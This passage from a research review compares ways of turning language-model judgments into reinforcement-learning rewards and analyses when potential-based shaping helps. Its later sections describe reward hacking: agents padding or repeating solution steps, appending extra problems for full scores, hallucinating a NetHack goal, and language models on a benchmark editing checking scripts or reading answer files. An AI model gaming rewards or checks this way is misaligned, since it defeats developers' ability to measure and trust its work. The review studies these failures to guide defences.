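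LEARN-Opt's favourable result depends on picking the best of ten runs, which requires a measure of true performance that the method was meant to do without. A developer with no such measure should expect a result closer to the average run. Some of the rewards also did much better with the random seed used in the search than with new seeds, which suggests that selection had partly fitted them to that seed. Eureka's poor average doesn't contradict its earlier results, since this version used a weaker model and half as many programs per round.

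### Programs that measure progress

A model can write a program that measures progress, and the developer can then turn that measure into a reward. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a short task description, the simulator's variables and three helper functions for measuring distances and rotations. When the task is to swing a cup, a good program returns one number for how well the hands grip the handles and another for how far they have turned the cup.

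Their method, ProgressCounts, divides the range of these numbers into about 1,000 bins and counts how often the agent visits each. The agent receives the ordinary reward for success plus a small bonus proportional to

1 / √(number of visits to the bin).

The bonus encourages the agent to reach levels of progress it has rarely reached before. It is not potential-based, so it can distort the goal early in training, but it shrinks with each visit to a bin. After 10,000 visits, it is a hundredth of its original size. A decoy state with a high progress score would therefore become less attractive over time, whereas a direct progress reward would give the same amount on every visit.

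ProgressCounts succeeded 59% of the time on average across the 20 two-handed tasks that Eureka used, which was 4% better than Eureka and 13% better than the experts' rewards. It needed only four programs per task, and Sarukkai and colleagues kept the one whose policy had the highest true success rate in a single training run. So the method has two safeguards, because it rewards success during training and selects programs by true success afterwards.

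They also took the best progress programs and paid the agent the sum of the progress numbers directly. Average success fell to 45%. Nearly nine-tenths of the difference came from three tasks:

| Task | ProgressCounts | Progress paid directly |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a door outward | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Using a kettle | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Removing a bottle cap | 0.94 | 0.04 |

In five of the 20 tasks, direct reward did slightly better. The direct-reward results come from one run per task, so small differences could be due to chance, but a fall from 0.94 to 0.04 is hard to attribute to chance. The success rates don't show whether the agents in the three failed tasks exploited the progress estimates or simply learned too slowly.

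ProgressCounts still depends on what the program measures. Without the helper functions, GPT-4 Turbo included an object's speed in its progress measure for a catching task, and success fell from 76% to zero. When the model also had to choose the bins, its ranges for several variables in the cup task were wrong, and success fell from 97% to zero.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of shaping against rewarding progress directly. In its system, PRM4RL, GPT-4o writes a list of subtasks, a rule for finding the current subtask from the state, and a function Φ that measures overall progress, all in one response. The agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) plus a bonus for success, and its policy also receives a description of the current subtask. The subtask depends only on the state, so Φ is an ordinary potential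 and a change of subtask leaves no extra term in the return, unlike in Hounwanou and colleagues' method.

In simulated robot tasks, PRM4RL did better than both Text2Reward and a method that rewarded only completed subtasks. In two difficult tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the reward program once, without a search, so the reward was not selected based on true success.

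The researchers then gave the agent Φ itself as the reward. Success rose at first and later fell, while the reward per episode kept rising, so the training reward ranked the later policy above an earlier one that completed the task more often. Slow learning can't explain the drop in success, because the agent kept getting better at collecting its reward. The experiment shows that a progress function can work well as a potential and still be a bad reward, but it can't separate the effect of the shaping formula from that of the success bonus, which this version apparently also lacked.

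### Rewards learned from comparisons

NetHack, a computer game about exploring a dungeon, has no simple formula for progress. In *Motif* (2023), a language model compares pairs of the short messages that appear during play. A neural network learns a score from these choices by the Bradley–Terry method, and the agent's reward is based on that score. In one example, Llama 2 70B preferred a message about a staircase to one about solid stone because it associated the staircase with possible progress. Another model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter, so it probably lacked the knowledge to judge the messages usefully.

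Motif divides the score by N³, where N is the number of times the agent has seen the message in the current episode. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. However often the agent repeats it, the total stays below

1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … ≈ 1.2.

An agent therefore gains little from triggering the same message over and over, but a Motif agent found another kind of exploit, which the next section describes.

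RL-VLM-F applies the same idea to camera images. VLM-PBRS took over its cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining the score, but in RL-VLM-F the score is the whole reward. As Müller and Kudenko point out, the method therefore needs more accurate labels than one that uses the score as a potential. (In their own tests, adding its score to a task reward interfered with learning in three of seven tasks.)

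### Code, comparisons, ratings and embeddings side by side

Klissarov and colleagues compared four ways of getting a reward from a model:

- The model writes reward code.
- The model compares pairs of observations, and a network learns a score from its choices.
- The model rates each observation from 0 to 5.
- A program turns the observation and the goal into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the reward is how similar they are.

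The tasks were five difficult web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and three Meta-World robot tasks. Llama 3 judged text and PaliGemma judged images. The agents received no reward from the environment, and the researchers used the true task measures only to grade the results. They took the training settings from earlier studies without tuning them and averaged each result over ten runs.

Comparisons were the only method that produced a useful reward in all four settings. Ratings did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and embeddings did worst overall. The results for code depended on whether it had suitable variables. GPT-4o's code, working from camera images, achieved 0% success without an expert demonstration and 79% with one. Llama 3's code, which had the robot's positions instead, went from 0% to 10% success once the researchers supplied background knowledge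 about the simulator's functions.

These results suggest that comparisons were the most reliable option when nobody could use true success to select the reward. They don't show that comparisons are better than Eureka, because Klissarov and colleagues based their code rewards on other methods, and Eureka's advantage comes largely from writing many programs and choosing between them by true success.

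Agents trained on comparisons also did about as well as agents trained on human-designed rewards, with average scores of 89.93 and 86.3 respectively. Extra training of the model for the robot tasks raised the first average. Before that training, agents succeeded in only 15% of attempts to sweep an object into a hole. About 100 images with captions written by GPT-4o were enough to raise that rate substantially.

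Two further tests show how such a reward can fail. Klissarov and colleagues changed the colour code in Wordle, and the model's comparisons then had almost no relation to the true value of a position. In NetHack, they removed the division by N³ and told the model to prefer sequences without repetition. This worked about as well as counting, but only if the model kept comparing new play as the agent learned. Performance collapsed when the set of comparisons was fixed, and also when the reward depended only on the current observation, which doesn't show whether the agent is repeating itself.

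### Robots that earn reward for each gain in progress

Some recent systems use no separate reward network and reward the agent whenever a vision-language model detects progress. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* tests this with R²VLM in a simulated home. After some training on household instructions, the agent practised for 50,000 steps on tasks with two to five stages. Its reward for each action was the change in R²VLM's progress estimate.

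| Reward during practice | Tasks completed | Average stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further practice | 42% | 2.20 |
| 1 for each finished stage | 42% | 2.02 |
| Progress according to Qwen2.5-VL | 37% | 1.87 |
| Progress according to R²VLM | 50% | 2.45 |

The developers made R²VLM from Qwen2.5-VL, a general model. When Qwen2.5-VL supplied the progress reward, the agent ended up worse than before practice. This is consistent with direct checks on similar household videos, where Qwen2.5-VL's estimates of the change in progress were off by an average of 10.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for R²VLM. A direct reward can evidently help if it is accurate, but it can undo earlier learning if it is not.

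The improvement comes from only a few tasks. The completion rates for two, three and four stages are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 tasks of each length. If so, R²VLM's gain over the starting policy is six more completed tasks. There was no gain on tasks with five stages.

Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic-VLA*, use direct progress rewards to improve a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A language model splits the task into subgoals, and VLAC, the progress model that compares pairs of images, estimates the progress on each. The reward for a whole attempt is

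w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …,

where Δₖ is the progress on subgoal k and wₖ is 1 minus the recent success rate on that subgoal. Suppose a robot turns on a stove in 90% of attempts but puts a pot on it in only 20%. The weights are then 0.1 and 0.8. Doing both earns 0.9, but placing the pot and ignoring the stove earns 0.8. If the robot starts to neglect the stove, its success rate on that subgoal falls and the weight rises again, so the reward keeps shifting toward whatever the robot does badly.

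The main tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On its long tasks, the starting policy succeeded 85.8% of the time. Practice raised this to 87.7% with a reward of 1 or 0 for each attempt, and to 91.3% with a plain progress reward. The adjustable weights brought it to 94.6%. Adding spoken-style suggestions during practice and a memory of earlier policies brought the complete system to 98.1%, compared with 94.4% for EVOLVE-VLA, an earlier method that also learns from estimated progress. The robots began with 50 demonstrations per task and already succeeded most of the time, so these results provide little evidence about learning from rare reward.

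In a harder test, a policy trained on the long tasks practised unfamiliar tasks without demonstrations. Success rose from 0% to 31.2%, while VLAC's average progress score reached 68.7%. The failed attempts must therefore have averaged at least about 55%, even if every successful one scored 100%. The robots may really have done half of the work in those attempts, or they may have learned to raise VLAC's score without making that much progress. We can't tell which from these two figures, because VLAC supplied both the reward and the progress score. Jin and Zhang name exploitation of the reward as a possible limitation.

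### Where potential-based shaping offers no protection

These systems differ in whether anything other than the model's judgment influenced the final policy.

| System | What the model supplied | Separate reward for success in training | True success helped select the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward program | No | Yes, in every round |
| LEARN-Opt | Reward program and measures for selecting it | No | Only when picking the best of ten runs |
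| ProgressCounts | Program for counting levels of progress | Yes | Yes, best of four |
| PRM4RL | Program used as a potential | Yes | No |
| Klissarov and colleagues' comparisons | Learned reward | No | No |
| R²VLM | Change in progress | No | No |
| Agentic-VLA | Weighted change in progress | No | No |

Potential-based shaping alone would not work for the systems without a reward for success. Shaping preserves whatever task reward already exists, so without one, the shaping bonus could not specify what the agent should do.

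Asking the model to judge success as well doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true goal is 20 steps away, but the model also accepts an unfinished state five steps away. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for judged success, finishing the task returns 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83 and stopping early returns 0.99⁴ = 0.96. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from both, so stopping early still returns more. A second model as the judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

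Those who favour direct rewards reply that some tasks have no success signal to train on. Klissarov and colleagues argue that learned rewards make reinforcement learning possible where there is no simulator and no list of variables, such as when a robot works with people. For such tasks, an imperfect reward may be better than none. The evidence for this can only be indirect, because researchers can grade an agent only on tasks where they can measure success. In Eureka's two-handed tasks, for instance, F was a reward for success, so a developer could have kept it in training and used the model's program as a potential.

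Success at a task can also be too laborious to measure throughout training but practical to check afterwards. A person can't watch millions of attempts, but could watch 50 by each of 16 trained policies, or 800 in total. With 50 attempts, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough to reject a reward that teaches the robot to stall, but not to detect a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts. Checking at intervals during training would help too. In PRM4RL's experiment that used the model's progress estimates directly as the reward, success rose before it fell, so a developer making such checks could have saved the policy when success was highest.

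## Training runs in which agents exploited the model's signal

Researchers can recognise exploitation only if they also measure true success, so most documented cases come from simulators, games and mathematics problems with known answers.

### A robot rewarded for an unfinished task

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on Assemble-Nut, a Meta-World task in which the arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL received a few frames from the episode so far and labeled the task complete (1) or incomplete (0). These labels were the only reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never put the nut on the peg.

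The model tended to classify the task as finished too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. To measure this, Gumbsch and colleagues cut three expert demonstrations into clips that ran from the start to different steps. The model rewarded 5.3% of the unfinished clips but only 0.6% of the finished ones. The 0.6% is probably a single clip, since each demonstration had at most 100 steps, but the model clearly failed to detect when the task was finished.

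Even with an error rate of only 5.3%, the model judged every step, so an agent that found a wrongly accepted view could keep collecting the reward for as long as it stayed there.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the model before training starts. A second vision-language model sees a labelled demonstration and some clips that the first one misjudged, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the proposal if it raises

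share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

Because the weight is so small, recognising every success can make up for at most one percentage point of false positives. An instruction that leads the model to always answer 0 therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered from such an instruction, so they ran the search ten times per task and kept the best result.

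| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The zeros come from the same clips that the program used to choose the instructions, so they don't measure the error rate on new behaviour. Some instructions also fit the demonstrations for the wrong reasons. One for closing a box required the robot to lift the closed box off the table, which isn't part of the task.

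Even so, agents learned much better with the new instructions. In these tests the model graded each episode once, at the end, and success rates in Meta-World rose by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, success was about 20% higher after 100 episodes and matched training on the true reward. The run with a reward at every step was only an illustration, so it is unknown whether a better instruction would have prevented exploitation there.

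### False rewards compared with missed successes

Demo2Reward misses many successes in order to avoid false ones. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the right choice. They gave agents written instructions for three games: Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with very rare rewards; a MiniGrid task of touching objects in order; and Crafter, a survival game. A vision-language model turned the agent's behaviour and the current instruction into embeddings, and the program added their similarity to the task reward. Once the reward added for an instruction totalled 2.0, the program moved on to the next instruction, whether or not the agent had carried out the current one.

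| Reward in training | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With a bonus for new observations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With similarity, latest image only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With similarity, recent images | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

These scores combine success rates on the separate instructions. In all three games, agents with the model's reward did worse than agents with no guidance. In Crafter, this was partly because the fixed instructions didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received reward for falling off cliffs, and they favoured easy actions that gave some reward, such as moving in one direction. When Huang and colleagues played a video backwards or negated an instruction with "do not", the similarity remained high.

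One experiment compared the two kinds of error by replacing the model with a program that knew the true positions. One version removed a share of the correct rewards. The other kept them all but added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same share of the map. The false rewards did more damage than the missing ones. In a related test with simulated rewards, false positives lowered the success rate from 100% to 73.3%.

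The comparison isn't quite even, because the same error rate per state produces many more false rewards than missed ones. If a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals, a 20% error rate removes two correct rewards but adds 200 false ones, worth 20 in total. The test is realistic in this respect, though, since most tasks have far more ways to fail than to succeed.

A model's precision on test data can overstate its precision in training, where success may be rarer. In Crafter, the models' precision on held-out recordings was 0.98, meaning that 98% of the successes they reported were real, yet the agents still did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar states, but the rarity of success would lower precision even in familiar ones. Suppose a model recognises 97% of successes and mistakes 1% of failures for successes. Its precision is 99% if half of the clips show success, but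 about 9% if only one in 1,000 does, as may happen early in training.

Huang and colleagues connect their result to the shortened-horizon bound of Cheng and colleagues. Underestimates raise this bound on bias, though overestimates can raise it by much more, so Huang and colleagues go too far when they argue that false negatives leave it unchanged.

Their remedy rewards the agent only once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a high threshold. It also subtracts the share of recent steps on which the model classified that instruction as fulfilled, so an instruction classified as fulfilled on 30% of steps gives a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. With the latest-image model, the remedy tripled the MiniGrid score to 37.5 but lowered the Crafter score to 7.95. Combined with the bonus for new observations, it scored 0.267 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone.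 The combination scored barely higher than the bonus alone in MiniGrid and much lower in Crafter.

More specialised models make similar mistakes when judging real robots. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google designed partly to estimate progress. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, and it overrated other attempts that had failed.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

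In the best-known case involving a language model's reward, the agent exploited something other than that reward. One NetHack task gives 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character more than five dungeon levels down. *Motif* added the language model's score to this task reward, weighting the task reward 100 times as heavily. Its agents completed the task about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations.

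When the developers watched the agents play, they found that the agents almost never left the first level. Instead, the agents had learned the following routine.

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and stay close without attacking it, even if it attacks.
4. Wait until the hallucination makes the monster look like the Oracle.

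The environment checked only whether a character that looked like the Oracle was next to the agent, so it recorded a success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which recounts this and other anecdotes, attributes the flaw to the environment's reward function, which didn't account for hallucination. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, probably because they didn't survive or explore enough. Adding the language model's score made agents better at both.

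When the developers reworded the prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning, the exploit disappeared and the agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The developers also tried a stricter check that counted success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents still solved the task under this check, though less often.

Potential-based shaping would not have prevented the exploit, because the hallucinating agent satisfied the task reward as written. A perfect progress score used as a potential might have led the agent toward the stairs first, but an agent that later discovered the mold would still have had good reason to use it.

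*Motif* also reports a failure that did come from the model's score. When the developers stopped dividing the score by the number of times a message had appeared, agents playing for points got stuck in loops. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a human player, but the agents had no actions for using them.

### Repeated and padded steps in written solutions

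Language models that learn to solve mathematics problems can receive reward from a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a written solution. Repetition is an easy exploit here because a language model can add a sentence at any point, whereas a robot needs time and luck to reach a new state. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trained language models against two ordinary process reward models. The reward climbed quickly, the solutions filled with repeated text, and accuracy fell.

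*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how one exploit can replace another. The developers trained a language model to write critiques of answers and rewarded it for resembling human critiques. At first they measured the share of human points it covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. They then switched to a measure that also penalises points with no human counterpart. Later in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The developers then told the judge to check for repetition before comparing the critiques.

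Which exploit pays depends on how the program combines the step scores. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried several formulas with a step-judging model trained without correct answers, and found that solutions could grow longer or shorter to gain reward. One of their formulas is

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (final verdict),

where the verdict is 1 if the judge accepts the whole solution. If one of four steps is wrong, the first term is 0.30. If the solver splits the other three steps into 19 small ones, it is 0.38, although the reasoning is no better. Another formula subtracts an average reward from every step and then adds up the results. When that average is positive, each extra step costs something, so a correct solution gains by having fewer steps.

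In a third exploit in the same study, unrelated to the number of steps, the solver appended another problem to its output and received a full score of 1.0. Rahman and colleagues' formulas block this by giving no reward if any text follows the answer.

With this check in place and only the final verdict as reward, their solver averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on the correct answers. A model-supplied reward that has exploits can therefore do better than a true one for a limited amount of training, if the developers find and block the exploits.

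*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding three more at 0.9 raises their sum from 2.0 to 4.7 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. Extra steps can never raise the minimum, and they may lower it, so this rule does not protect against solutions that are too short. In some of the study's runs, the solver wrote everything as one very long step, which the researchers traced to the way they subtracted an average. In others, it wrote no real steps, and the step-scoring model gave high scores to meaningless text because its score for each step did not reflect that nothing useful followed. A run with double weight on the step scores collapsed at training step 365, with a sharp drop in reward and accuracy.

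### Paying for changes in the chance of success

Another remedy, suggested by potential-based shaping, is to reward the change in the estimated chance of success. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes an ideal version for a language model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. Let V(s) be the probability that a partial proof s will end as a valid proof, and assume that a single error ruins the proof.

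Suppose three steps remain and each has an 80% chance of being right. V is then 0.512, and it rises to 0.64, 0.8 and finally 1 as the steps succeed. The changes are 0.128, 0.16 and 0.2, which total 0.488. If the first step is right and the second is wrong, the changes are 0.128 and −0.64, which total −0.512. From this starting point, every successful attempt totals 0.488 and every failed one −0.512, regardless of the number of steps. The difference is 1, the same as if the only reward were 1 for a valid proof. A repeated step that leaves the chance of success unchanged adds nothing.

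The total is right only if the last value of V comes from a real check and not from a model's estimate.

*Linking Process to Outcome* proposes a method that ties the reward for each step to the final outcome. In the same experiments, this method avoided the pattern of rising reward, repeated text and falling accuracy. This is direct evidence that a better link to the outcome can stop padding, at least for the length of training tested.

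Kim and Yun's actual reward is much simpler than V. Lean checks the whole proof and reports the first step that fails. If the proof is valid, every step scores 1. Otherwise, the steps before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. The program adds these scores to an ordinary reward for valid proofs.

They show that the step scores can also be written as differences in a potential, but say that this is an interpretation and not a guarantee of optimality. The disclaimer is necessary because the shaping theorem requires a single value for each state, and their potential depends on what happens later. They set the potential of the finished proof to 0 and work backwards, choosing each earlier value so that the differences match the scores. The same starting theorem then has a potential of −10 in a valid ten-step proof and 0.8 in a ten-step attempt that first fails at step five. If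 a state's potential can vary like this, any sequence of rewards can be written as differences, including the reward in the decoy loop.

If the program added up the step scores, a valid 20-step proof would score twice as high as a valid 10-step proof, which would encourage padding. Kim and Yun instead apply each score only to the first word or symbol of its step, without adding the scores of later steps. Average proof length stayed stable during training. Limits of 1,024 tokens and 15 seconds of checking time may have helped.

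With 64 attempts per problem, their method proved 59.2% of the competition-style problems in MiniF2F, compared with 57.9% for training on valid proofs alone and 56.7% before training. On ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, all three results were about 19%.

The step scores reliably show whether a step is correct, since Lean checks each one, but a correct step may do nothing to advance the proof. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called an automatic procedure that couldn't handle the remaining goal. Only the final call received the larger penalty. The nine useless substitutions received the same score as nine steps of a nearly complete proof.

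### Which incentives shaping would remove

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies exploits by what the agent takes advantage of: superficial features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, the judge, or the environment. Classifying them by how the agent collects the undeserved reward is more useful for deciding whether shaping would help. The table assumes that the developer keeps a separate task reward, uses the model's score as a potential, and sets the final potential to 0.

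| How the agent gains | Examples | Does shaping remove the incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Repeated critiques and solution steps; NetHack agents seeking unusable objects | Yes |
| Waiting in a high-scoring state | A robot collecting reward at every step for an unfinished task | Yes |
| False success | The appended problem; the hallucinated Oracle | Only if the task reward doesn't make the same mistake |
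| Errors on unfamiliar states | Reward for falling off cliffs | Yes, but misleading bonuses may keep appearing |

An agent moving in a loop loses whatever it gained by entering a high-scoring state when it leaves that state. This holds for written solutions too, as long as the potential depends on the whole text so far and the program doesn't discount later steps. If repeating a sentence raises the score from 0.6 to 0.7, the solver gets 0.1 at once and loses it when the potential returns to 0 at the end. A solver that hasn't yet learned about the later loss may still repeat the sentence for a while.

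The pull toward a high-scoring state can be stronger when the agent waits there. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot is in an unfinished state that the model scores at 0.9. Another step in this state brings a penalty of 0.009, while leaving for a state with a score of 0 brings an immediate penalty of 0.9. The total discounted penalty is the same either way, but a robot that hasn't yet found the task reward gets a small immediate penalty for staying and a large one for leaving. Shaping therefore removes the incentive for the "semantic trap", but an agent can still stay in the trap for much of its training.

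False success is different because it can affect the task reward. In the Assemble-Nut run, the model's answer was the only reward, so shaping would have had no true goal to preserve. If a simulator's success check had been the task reward, the model's answers could have served as a potential. They would then have encouraged the robot to hold the nut away from the peg, but further training could have corrected this. In the run where the agent appended another problem, a correct check would also have removed the incentive to do so. NetHack had a separate check, but it was wrong, and the solution was to repair it.

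Unfamiliar states can produce any of the other three patterns. Shaping cancels each false score, but the agent only learns that a score was false after visiting that state or a similar one. In a small grid the agent soon learns which scores are false, but a robot with a camera can keep reaching new views with new errors, so the early pull of false scores may return throughout training. Filters like Robo-Dopamine's address this problem directly.

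### How common exploitation is

These cases don't show how often exploitation happens, because researchers are more likely to describe a run in detail when something went wrong. Gumbsch and colleagues also changed their usual set-up to ask the model for a reward at every step, so that the effect would be easier to see.

Agents don't always take an available exploit. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audited a language model that received a bonus of 3.0 for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the model wrote an average of 6.1 lines. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 vs. 5.5) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic in them (63% vs. 51%), so the model doesn't seem to have filled its solutions with empty lines. The test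 was easy to pass, however, because a fourth line earned no further bonus and the model usually wrote more than three anyway.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did measure how often models exploit shortcuts, though in a different kind of task. It gave 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 tasks such as analysing logs and building data pipelines. Each task had an honest solution but also shortcuts, such as a file containing the answers or a checking script that the model could edit. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. The two models differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

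Removing the shortcuts cut exploitation by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. Exploit rates therefore depend heavily on the environment as well as on the model. A model that showed no exploits may also have a true rate above zero. Each model did 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks. If each counts as one trial, a model with a true rate of almost 4% would have a 5% chance of showing no exploits.

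These rates can't be applied to progress scores. Thaman tested finished models on tasks with shortcuts built in deliberately, while an agent that learns from a progress score searches for weaknesses in that score over thousands or millions of steps. Estimating a rate for such agents would take many training runs on tasks chosen in advance, with true success measured in every run.
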